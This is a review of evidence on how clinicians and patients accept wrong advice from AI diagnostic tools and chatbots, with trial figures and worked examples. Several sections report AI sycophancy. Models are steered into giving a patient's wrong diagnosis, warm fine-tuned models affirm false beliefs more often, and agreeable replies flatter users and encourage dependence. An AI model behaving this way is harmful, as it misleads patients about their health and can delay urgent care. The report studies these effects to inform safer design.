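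In 34 pairs, a pathologist who was right unaided saw a wrong AI prediction. Pathologists kept the right diagnosis in 22 of these and gave it up in 12, for an RSR of 65%. In another 797 pairs, the AI was right and the unaided pathologist was wrong. Pathologists got 473 of these right with the AI, for a RAIR of 59%. These rates are close to the 65% and 64% that Chanda and colleagues found among dermatology physicians using an LLM, though both RSR figures are based on few decisions. The 120 pairs come from just 15 cases, each read by eight people.

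The two readings took place weeks apart, so some of the 12 losses may be ordinary inconsistency. Pathologists also gave up correct diagnoses when the AI was right, but in only 20 of about 4,350 pairs, so inconsistency probably explains few of the 12. It might explain more than this rate suggests, because the cases an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

A supplier could truthfully quote the 0.2%, but if the system were wrong in 10% of cases at another hospital, the same behaviour by pathologists would lead to roughly four times as much harm. Guo and colleagues found that performance can fall in this way when they tested the AI on a task outside the reader trial, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It did markedly worse on new patients than it had in internal testing.

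### No trace of copying in the notes

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for over-reliance in real consultations. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A chatbot called PreA interviewed two-thirds of the patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote a referral report for each with a history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes after an unassisted PreA interview, compared with 4.41 minutes without PreA.

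The researchers then tested whether an algorithm could use a specialist's notes to detect whether the patient had used PreA. It did little better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.57 (F1 combines two kinds of accuracy). The paper calls this "compelling evidence" that physicians were not directly adopting the chatbot's content.

That conclusion goes too far. If PreA got the diagnosis wrong in 3 reports out of 100 and specialists copied all three errors, the other 97 notes would look just as they would have without PreA, and the algorithm would still fail. PreA's diagnoses also agreed with the specialists' in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. When a chatbot and a specialist usually reach the same diagnosis, the specialist will write much the same notes whether copying or judging independently. The specialists' feedback suggests that they did use the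 diagnoses, since 63 of the 111 named the preliminary diagnostic suggestions among PreA's most valuable features.

The comparison is evidence against wholesale copying of a distinctive style or pattern of care. But it can't show how often clinicians accept wrong advice, because it pools correct and incorrect reports.

### Experience

The best-known evidence on experience predates the spread of LLMs in clinics. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. There was no AI, and the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. Sánchez reports the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

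| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the mammograms right. The drops in accuracy compare right advice with wrong advice, so, like the gap in the ChatGPT trial, they include both the loss of helpful advice and the new errors that wrong advice caused. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but because 12 of the 40 main suggestions were wrong, it is poor evidence of how often this would happen in a screening clinic.

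A smaller eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes does compare readers with their own unaided performance. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. These missed cancers are errors of omission, which a test that counts only accepted suggestions would leave out.

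In other studies, experienced clinicians seem more reluctant to follow the AI, whether or not it is right. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that ear specialists at professor level accepted the AI's advice in 65.8% of the cases where it disagreed with them, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior ones. But the professors made the right diagnosis in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the advice.

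In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of such reluctance among 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience. They kept 86% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, which looks excellent next to the other studies that allow the same calculation, but they also accepted only 10% of the AI's corrections.

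| Study | Clinicians | RAIR | RSR | Right answers contradicted by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 10% | 86% | 569 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | 64% | 65% | 48 |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 pathologists | 59% | 65% | 34 |
| Cusacovich and colleagues (estimated from counts) | 13 family physicians | 50% | 39% | about 15 |

The dermatologists' two rates add up to 96%, about what random switching would produce, so their high RSR mostly reflects how rarely they changed their minds. By another measure in the same study, they relied slightly more on correct advice than on wrong advice, but AI support raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point. Dermatologists with more experience tended to rely less on the AI. A clinic staffed by similar dermatologists would see few errors caused by the AI but would get almost no benefit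 from it.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, cites studies in which experts and people with more confidence in themselves followed wrong advice less. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, those with more training had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias, although the paper cautions that so large an effect from so small a sample needs confirming. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, however, cites research in which clinicians show the same biases as everyone else. Seniority seems to lower the average rate of over-reliance, but any senior clinician may still accept wrong advice.

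### Specialty, workload and willingness to think

Specialties are hard to compare because studies of different specialties also use different tasks. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with the dermatologists' low reliance, and notes that the dermatologists were specialists classifying images while its own participants judged short primary care cases. Either specialization or the type of task could explain the difference in reliance.

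The lung trial suggests that the task may matter more than the specialty. The same eight pathologists matched the AI's wrong answer in 46% of readings when deciding whether a tumour had started in the lung, and in 92% when telling two types of lung cancer apart. Each figure comes from only three cases, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but they show how much one group's rate can vary with the material. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct AI support and 40.0% with incorrect support. Here too, we can't conclude much about child psychiatry as a specialty unless we know how hard the cases were unaided.

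There is little direct evidence on how workload affects clinicians' acceptance of wrong advice. Cusacovich and colleagues tested whether the AI helped less when a physician had handled more consultations in the previous two hours. The estimate was in that direction, but the interval included no effect, and it concerned the AI's overall benefit, not the acceptance of wrong suggestions. The physicians were also working from home and had been told to find a quiet place. Older research on automation found that people monitor machines poorly while doing other tasks, which gives reason to expect worse checking in a clinic that is running late.

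The main predictors of reliance that Küper and colleagues report are experience and a general propensity to trust technology, which raised reliance by raising trust in the system. They also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which might be expected to make people question the AI more. It was not among the main predictors they report, so a hospital would have little basis for choosing or assigning staff by their need-for-cognition scores.

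Screening out people who are too impressed by computers might not help much either. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so part of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to a plausible adviser.

### Applying the results to one clinic

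A buyer can safely assume that some clinicians will accept some wrong advice, including senior clinicians and those with AI training, but the trials are much less useful for predicting how often. Suppose a clinic makes 10,000 AI-assisted decisions a year and its clinicians would get 8,000 of them right unaided (the numbers are invented). If the AI contradicts 2% of those right answers, 160 are at risk. The clinic would lose about 23 of them a year at the RSR of the dermatologists in Küper's study, about 56 at the pathologists' RSR, and about 97 at the rate estimated for the Madrid physicians.

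The AI's error rate matters just as much. If the AI contradicted 5% of the right answers instead of 2%, each of those losses would be 2.5 times as large. A vendor's published accuracy may not be enough to determine which rate applies, because the rate depends on the clinic's patients and on whether the AI fails on cases clinicians find easy or cases they would have missed anyway.

The clinic can find this out before anyone relies on the system by running the AI in the background on a sample of its own cases, as the Madrid researchers did for their comparison group, and counting how often the AI is wrong when the clinician is right. To estimate RSR, it then needs a before-and-after test on its own staff, using its own kinds of cases and, if possible, ordinary working conditions. If the clinic is too small for a precise estimate, it can still work out the yearly loss at RSRs of 40% and 85%,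 and ask whether it would buy the system at the worse figure.

The rate in current practice could be higher or lower than in the trials, for two reasons. First, both the ChatGPT trial and the Madrid simulation used versions of GPT-4o, which has since been replaced by far stronger models. Newer models should give wrong advice less often, but their remaining errors may be harder to spot. Second, the trials mostly observed people over a few hours or weeks with a new tool. After a year of mostly right answers, clinicians may check less, and some may have lost part of the skill they need to check.

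## Estimating how often patients accept wrong advice

When an AI contradicts a right answer, patients seem to give it up about as often as clinicians do, though there is little evidence for comparing them. In a trial with members of the public, the RSR against wrong advice from ChatGPT was 61%, close to the 65% found for both the dermatology physicians and the pathologists. But patients are more likely than clinicians to start with a wrong idea, which the AI may fail to correct or may even confirm. RSR doesn't count these cases, so it covers a smaller share of what can go wrong for patients.

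### Why patients check differently

Unlike a GP, a patient at home has no colleague to ask about a doubtful answer and no training in comparing diagnoses or judging how reliable an answer is for their own case. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on human-like and machine-like voices in self-diagnosis, points out that this leaves patients little independent basis for checking an answer.

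Patients do have experience of illness. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, interviewed 24 people in Germany as they worked through written cases with ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks about symptoms and suggests how urgently to seek care. Participants compared the advice with what they already knew and readily accepted it if it fitted. When the advice clashed sharply with their own view, some felt confused and decided to see a doctor quickly. Patients can notice a wrong answer this way if it contradicts their experience, but "anxiety" fits everything the breathless woman knows, because she has had a dispute at work and slept badly.

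A chatbot's reply can also seem tailored to the user even when the model has seen only a short message. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* warns that patients may therefore take general information as advice about their own case. The reply about anxiety might correctly explain why stressed people feel breathless and still be dangerous for someone who had surgery three weeks ago.

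### A trial with first and final answers

Kopka and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in March 2024 with 600 people without professional medical training. Each person read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada and chose again.

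Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before, 54.2% after). People who were right at first and then saw wrong advice kept the right answer in 21 of 29 cases with Ada (72%) and 22 of 36 with ChatGPT (61%).

The trial doesn't provide a usable RAIR, because the paper's counts of people who switched to right advice are inconsistent with its accuracy figures, but the totals still limit what the RAIR could be. In the ChatGPT group, 135 of 299 people started with a wrong answer. Only 50 people changed their answer, and the number of right answers fell by two, so at most 24 people (18% of the 135) can have moved from wrong to right. In the Ada group, at least 42 of the 141 people who started with a wrong answer (30%) moved to a right one.

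Of the 50 people who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose more urgent care, and the share of self-care cases that people judged correctly fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Much of the wrong advice they accepted was therefore probably to see a doctor unnecessarily, which wastes time and money but is seldom dangerous.

The RSR could be quite different for advice that wrongly reassures. Laypeople tend to be cautious when they decide alone, according to Kopka and colleagues, so they might resist false reassurance more. But if many patients turn to AI for relief from uncertainty, they might welcome it. Anyone testing a product for patients should measure the RSR separately for the two kinds of wrong advice.

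### What patients leave out

Participants in that trial read advice based on a complete description of the symptoms. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford had people talk to the chatbots themselves. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes this as a randomised trial with nearly 1,300 participants, who had to name the likely condition and the right next step in scenarios written by doctors. The trial used ten scenarios and three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines.

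Participants who used a chatbot identified the right condition about 34% of the time (The Star, *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026), and 43% chose the right next step (Riddle, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). Neither result was better than the control group's. Yet when the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the chatbots named the right condition 94% of the time.

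Two opposite behaviours could explain the gap between 94% and 34%. Participants might have described the symptoms so poorly that the chatbots were right only 34% of the time, and then followed every answer. In that case, the remedy would be a chatbot that asks better questions. Or the chatbots might have named the right condition in 94% of conversations, and participants might have picked it out in only 36% of those, in which case the remedy would be a chatbot that gives clearer answers.

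About half of the mistakes appeared to come from participants leaving out important information, but the chatbots also mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart. The trial is therefore good evidence that access to a capable chatbot did not improve people's decisions, but it doesn't show how often they accepted wrong advice.

The Star gives two examples of how small omissions changed the advice. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details such as their location and frequency, and the chatbot suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Two others had the same scenario of a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and the chatbot advised going to an emergency room. The other wrote "terrible headache", and the chatbot suggested resting in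 a dark room.

A doctor would have asked how the headache started. Patients who don't know that a fact is missing can't check how its absence affects the answer. The breathless woman, for example, might never think to mention her knee.

Incomplete descriptions also led to wrong answers in a test by Zada and colleagues, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. They gave ChatGPT-4.0 prompts with information missing, to imitate real self-diagnosis, and expert and lay evaluators both judged only 31% of the 94 answers correct. Complete information doesn't prevent all errors. In a separate test reported by Riddle, AI rated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were.

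OpenAI has since retired the model that Bean and colleagues tested, and told reporters that current ChatGPT models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more questions should recover some of the missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a way to test this on newer Gemini, Claude and OpenAI models. In two of its cases, one of them about calf pain, a simulated patient answers only what the model asks, whereas a fixed script would reveal the decisive facts even if the model never asked for them. This test can show whether a chatbot would find out about the knee operation, but only a trial with people can show whether they would then act on the chatbot's answer.

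### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Some studies avoid the problem of missing information by giving people finished answers to judge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients, and generated new answers with GPT-3, a model now many generations old. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and 56% counted as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people imagined they were the patient and each read ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

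| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers only slightly below the high-accuracy ones, and their willingness to follow the advice did not differ by a statistically significant amount. An answer counted as low-accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The low-accuracy group therefore includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones, so the 87% isn't a rate of accepting wrong advice.

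People did much better in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a survey of 115 adults. Participants agreed that advice was accurate in 75% of judgements when it was accurate and 23% when it was inaccurate. For inaccurate advice, the figure ranged from 11% for an answer about heartburn to 36% for one about a headache with disturbed vision.

The two studies probably got different results because they tested different kinds of errors. Denecke and Gabarron told an AI tool to write inaccurate advice, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than the ones GPT-3 made unprompted. Denecke and Gabarron also classified the advice themselves, without having a clinician check it. As models improve, the obvious errors should disappear first, so Shekar and colleagues' results may be a better guide to how people will handle the errors that remain.

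Habit may also affect how well people notice errors. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, one with 338 students and one with 563 online workers. Participants saw a patient's hospital discharge instructions next to a GPT-4o version that was either faithful or wrong in three critical places. They could find the errors just by comparing the two texts.

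On average, people trusted the faithful version more, but the difference was smaller among those who said they habitually depended on AI. In the student experiment, each extra point on a five-point dependency scale narrowed the gap in trust by about 0.4 points. Putting key passages in bold did not help.

The researchers measured dependency rather than assigning it, so careless readers may be more likely to become dependent on AI. They also recorded trust, not what people would do. Even so, the result suggests that an easy check isn't enough if the reader sees no reason to make it.

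### When the patient already has a diagnosis in mind

Patients often tell a chatbot what they think is wrong with them, which can change the advice they get. One reason is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) measured the effect by having one LLM play the patient and another the doctor.

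The study used 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In the standard version, the simulated patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong options, which the researchers had chosen because it was plausible, and kept stressing the facts that supported it. The contrary facts stayed in the conversation but got less emphasis. After three rounds, the model playing the doctor chose one of four answers.

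The researchers also tried adding one of three instructions to the model's prompt. The first told it to look for bias in what the patient said, the second to consider all relevant medical aspects, and the third to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding. The last three columns show how much each instruction changed accuracy with the biased patient, in percentage points.

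| Model | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Look for bias | Consider everything | Separate facts from opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | +2.2 | +4.8 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | −2.5 | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | −2.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | +0.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | +7.8 | +4.6 | −5.9 |
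| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | +1.8 | +4.3 | −2.5 |

Every model did worse with the biased patient, by 7 to 39 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to the level of random guessing, and 81% of its wrong answers were the patient's own diagnosis, so it gave the patient's wrong diagnosis in about 61% of its consultations. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in about 16%.

Some of this agreement would have happened anyway, because the researchers chose the most misleading wrong option as the patient's belief. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of steering, since both versions used the same cases.

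Only the instruction to consider everything helped all six models. It recovered more than half of GPT-4o's loss (4.8 of 8.5 points) but little of GPT-4o-Mini's (2.5 of 22). Telling the model to look for bias may have worked poorly because the patient's slanted account was mostly real symptoms. Asking it to separate facts from opinions lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

Having a second model choose the final answer worked better for most models. Zuo and colleagues let the first model hold the conversation, then passed the transcript to o1-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning. With the biased patient, this raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for five of the models, though not for GPT-4o. When o1-mini handled the whole consultation, the patient's bias lowered its accuracy by only about two points.

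All of these models are old, and o1-mini's result suggests that newer reasoning models are harder to steer. The simulated patient was also more stubborn than many real ones, so the experiment may overstate the usual effect.

Neither RAIR nor RSR measures the harm that steering does. Suppose the breathless woman writes that stress at work is making her short of breath, and the chatbot agrees. She was wrong at first and the AI is wrong too, so neither denominator includes her case. Her case affects the formula for final accuracy only by lowering *a*, the AI's accuracy when the person is wrong.

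A tester who gives the chatbot neutral vignettes will therefore overestimate *a* for patients who state a wrong belief. In the simulation, GPT-4o's accuracy with such patients was 74%, compared with the 82% expected from neutral cases. To include this effect, the tester can ask participants for a first answer and then let them write to the chatbot in their own words.

### What people say they do

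In surveys, people don't appear to believe everything a chatbot tells them. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about how they look for health information online, and 63 of them used LLM chatbots. Among these chatbot users, 12 (19%) cross-checked what the chatbot told them and 30 (48%) followed its advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

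If people trusted chatbots more than other sources, we would expect a higher share to have followed the chatbots' advice. Perhaps they asked chatbots more background questions, where the answers contained no advice to follow, or ignored answers they doubted. Someone who has decided to ignore an answer has no need to check it, which might help explain why the share who followed the advice and the share who checked it were both low.

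But at least 18 of the 30 users who followed the advice did so without cross-checking, even if everyone who cross-checked also followed it. The survey doesn't show how many of them got wrong advice. With only 63 users, the true share following advice could be from about 36% to 60%.

People also seem to discount advice when they know it comes from AI. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed health information to 142 people and varied both its real source and its label. Participants trusted text written by an LLM more than text written by human professionals, but they trusted both less when labeled as AI. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* cites experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's.

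Because the answers in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues were unlabelled, the results show how convincing AI text is but may overstate how readily people who know they are using a chatbot would follow it. Discounting all AI advice doesn't make reliance appropriate, however, because people then reject more correct advice (lower RAIR) as well as more wrong advice (higher RSR).

### The cost of rejecting good advice

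Patients report benefits from chatbots. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 users in China, who said that AI helped them judge how serious their symptoms were, prepare questions and understand what the doctor told them. In a follow-up survey of 546 people, those who thought more highly of the AI's explanations tended to report taking a more active part in consultations.

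The survey included only people who had seen a clinician in the previous six months. It would therefore miss many of the people most likely to have been harmed, those who didn't see a doctor because an answer had reassured them.

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, studied 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China. Participants rated AI's convenience at 9.05 out of 10, valued it as preparation for appointments, and said they would follow their doctor if the two disagreed. That is a sensible safeguard for patients who have a doctor to ask, but the researchers note that access to diabetes specialists in China is uneven.

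Doctors disagree about how much patients should use these tools. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that he encourages patients to use them because care is hard to afford and access, and the advice is "better than what you would get from your second cousin". Adam Rodman of Harvard recommends using AI before or after a doctor's visit but discourages people from using it to triage emergencies. The breathless woman would have difficulty following that advice because she doesn't know she has an emergency.

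For people with limited access to a doctor, rejecting right advice could easily be a larger problem than accepting wrong advice. In an invented example, 1,000 of them consult an accurate chatbot, and 500 would choose the right level of care unaided. The chatbot gives wrong advice to 30 of those 500, and at an RSR of 60%, 12 of them give up a right answer. It gives right advice to 400 of the other 500, and at a RAIR of 30%, 120 of them accept it and 280 don't.

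Now suppose a stern warning makes users more suspicious, raising RSR to 80% but cutting RAIR to 20%. With the warning, 6 fewer people make a new error, but 40 more miss a correction. The warning would be worth adding only if a new error did nearly seven times as much harm as a missed correction. That could be true if the new errors were mostly missed emergencies and the missed corrections were mostly unnecessary appointments.

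## Choosing how warm the system should sound

A friendlier tone might have the opposite effect to a stern warning, leading patients to accept more advice, both right and wrong. It might also make the advice itself less accurate. Anyone deciding how warm a medical chatbot should sound has to consider both effects. There is fairly strong evidence that warmth can make a model less accurate, but the evidence on whether it makes people check less is mixed, and most of it comes from outside medicine.

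### Warmth and the accuracy of the model

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) gave five language models extra training, known as fine-tuning, to make them sound warmer. They used 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten to be more empathetic, informal and validating, with instructions to keep the facts the same. They then asked the original and warm versions the same 500 medical exam questions, 500 trivia questions, 500 questions about common falsehoods and 125 about conspiracy theories.

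The warm versions had higher error rates on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, from starting rates of 4% to 35%. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026), under the same title, gives a medical example. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models will reply that this is a hoax. A warm model might reply that "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack" and add that it can sometimes bring relief.

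Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to each question, such as a wrong guess ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London") or a line about feeling sad. Some of these remarks widened the gap between the warm and original versions.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
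| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Patients often write when they are upset or already have a diagnosis in mind, so a supplier that tests its warm chatbot only on neutral exam questions will underestimate how much the warmth reduces its accuracy.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* and the paper's abstract both give the rise in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points. That range is higher than the average rise on any of the four question sets, so it must describe particular models or the harder conditions. For a plain medical question, 8.6 points is the better figure.

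Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether warmth was responsible for the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter on average (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

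One possible explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns warmth from human text also learns to avoid contradiction. That would fit the finding that the effect is larger when users state a false belief, because the right answer then has to contradict them.

Many product teams instruct a model to be friendly instead of fine-tuning it. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this with three models, accuracy again tended to fall, but by less than with fine-tuning and not on every model or task. The largest drops, of up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another, came when the user stated a false belief. An instruction is therefore probably the safer way to add warmth, though a team still has to test the result.

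All five models are now old, and large developers use more elaborate training than this. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is uncertain how the trade-off will appear in deployed products. A newer model may well sound kind without becoming less accurate. But the warm versions kept their scores on the standard tests while doing worse elsewhere, so a high benchmark score isn't enough to show that a new model avoids the trade-off.

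A loss of accuracy does harm even if people check warm answers as carefully as neutral ones. It can also change which of two versions is the better choice. In the invented hospital audit, both versions gave identical advice, and the polished one led to more right decisions than the plain one (843 per 1,000 against 828). Suppose the polish also made the AI 8.6 points less accurate, whether the clinician was right or wrong at first. The polished version would then lead to about 780 right decisions per 1,000, and clinicians using it would abandon 91 right answers instead of 49.

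### Sycophancy

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models were about 40% more likely than the original models to affirm a user's false belief. This is sycophancy in the narrow sense of endorsing a factual claim, such as a patient's wrong diagnosis.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study a broader form of sycophancy, in which the model endorses the user's actions or self-image. The model can do this even while contradicting what the user wrote, for example when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and it replies that they did what was right for them.

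Their experiments are the main recent evidence on how an agreeable AI affects people's judgement. In one, 804 people imagined being in a dispute. Online readers had judged their side to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. Each person then read an AI reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The researchers also made half of the replies sound warm and human-like and the other half neutral and machine-like.

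People who read a reply that endorsed them rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 1.3 points less willing to make amends. Whether the reply's tone was friendly or flat had no significant effect on either rating.

The effect also appeared, though it was smaller (about 1.0 and 0.5 points), when 800 people discussed their own real conflicts in a live chat. In a third experiment, with 801 people, the researchers attributed the same replies to either a human or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsements influenced them just as much. Telling patients they are talking to an AI may therefore lower their trust without reducing its influence on them.

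People also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to come back for similar advice. Fortune (2026) reports that they rated endorsing and disapproving replies about equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery. A company that uses user ratings to choose between two versions of a chatbot will tend to pick the more sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because of its sycophancy.

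These disputes were between people and involved no medical facts. The researchers also did not include a neutral reply, so the two-point difference is between the extremes of endorsement and disapproval. Still, the breathless woman's case is similar. If she writes that she is probably just stressed and the chatbot agrees, rewriting its reply in a cooler tone is unlikely to help her. The designer has to stop the model from agreeing, as in the earlier experiment where simulated patients steered models towards a wrong diagnosis.

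### Warmth and people's checking

In an experiment with 199 people, Yazan and colleagues varied only the tone of a chatbot's answers to six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first showed they could recognise themselves in a mirror. Each answer appeared beside its question, along with a button for searching the web. The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

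When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer (*p* = .030, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if warmth had no effect). But warmth did not significantly change how many questions people got right in those cases (*p* = .347), or whether they looked anything up. Both results can be true because each question had three wrong options, so some of the people who agreed with the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

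The data don't really support the paper's conclusion that warmth leads people to agree with wrong answers in particular. The warm version raised the odds of agreement by nearly as much when the chatbot was right (about 1.9 times, *p* = .057), so a simpler reading is that warmth made people somewhat more agreeable in general. If so, RAIR would rise and RSR would fall. Even this reading is tentative, because only one of the nine statistical analyses in which the paper estimates an effect of warmth has a *p*-value below the usual threshold of .05.

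The experiment may also have left little room for tone to affect checking. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 never opened one. People seem to have checking habits before they start, and a few emojis might not change the behavior of someone who always or never checks.

A second experiment gave a different result. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood-barrier project. Participants made a decision, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. Some got an assistant that used greetings, praise and emojis, and some got one that explained its points through their job or hobbies.

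Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than with the neutral assistant (*p* = .031). One untested explanation in the paper is that emojis made the assistant look less competent. Warmth combined with personal explanations was about as persuasive as the neutral version. These differences in style had no detectable effect on people's decisions (*p* = .607 for warmth). In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

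Participants in all four groups switched at a high rate, so the assistant had plenty of influence without any warmth. But this experiment can't measure over-reliance, because the city is fictional and neither side was right. Participants also had nothing to lose. A patient who fears a heart attack may respond to kindness differently from someone judging an imaginary budget.

Both experiments compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one that participants already found fairly warm, rating it 4.8 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 4.5 in the second. The experiments therefore tested the effect of adding praise and emojis to a modern chatbot, which is a narrower question than whether a friendly chatbot is riskier than a truly impersonal one.

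The symptom-checker experiment in *What's the Difference?* used a medical task and a stronger contrast between voices. Its 81 participants read short cases, picked one of three diagnoses, heard a recommendation and then chose again, for a total of 648 decisions. They heard either an expressive voice with audible breaths and hesitations or a flat, plainly synthetic one. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent.

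Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted their first choice and 1.2% of the time when it confirmed that choice. The voice made no significant difference to either figure or to participants' confidence, which rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale after confirmation and barely moved after contradiction.

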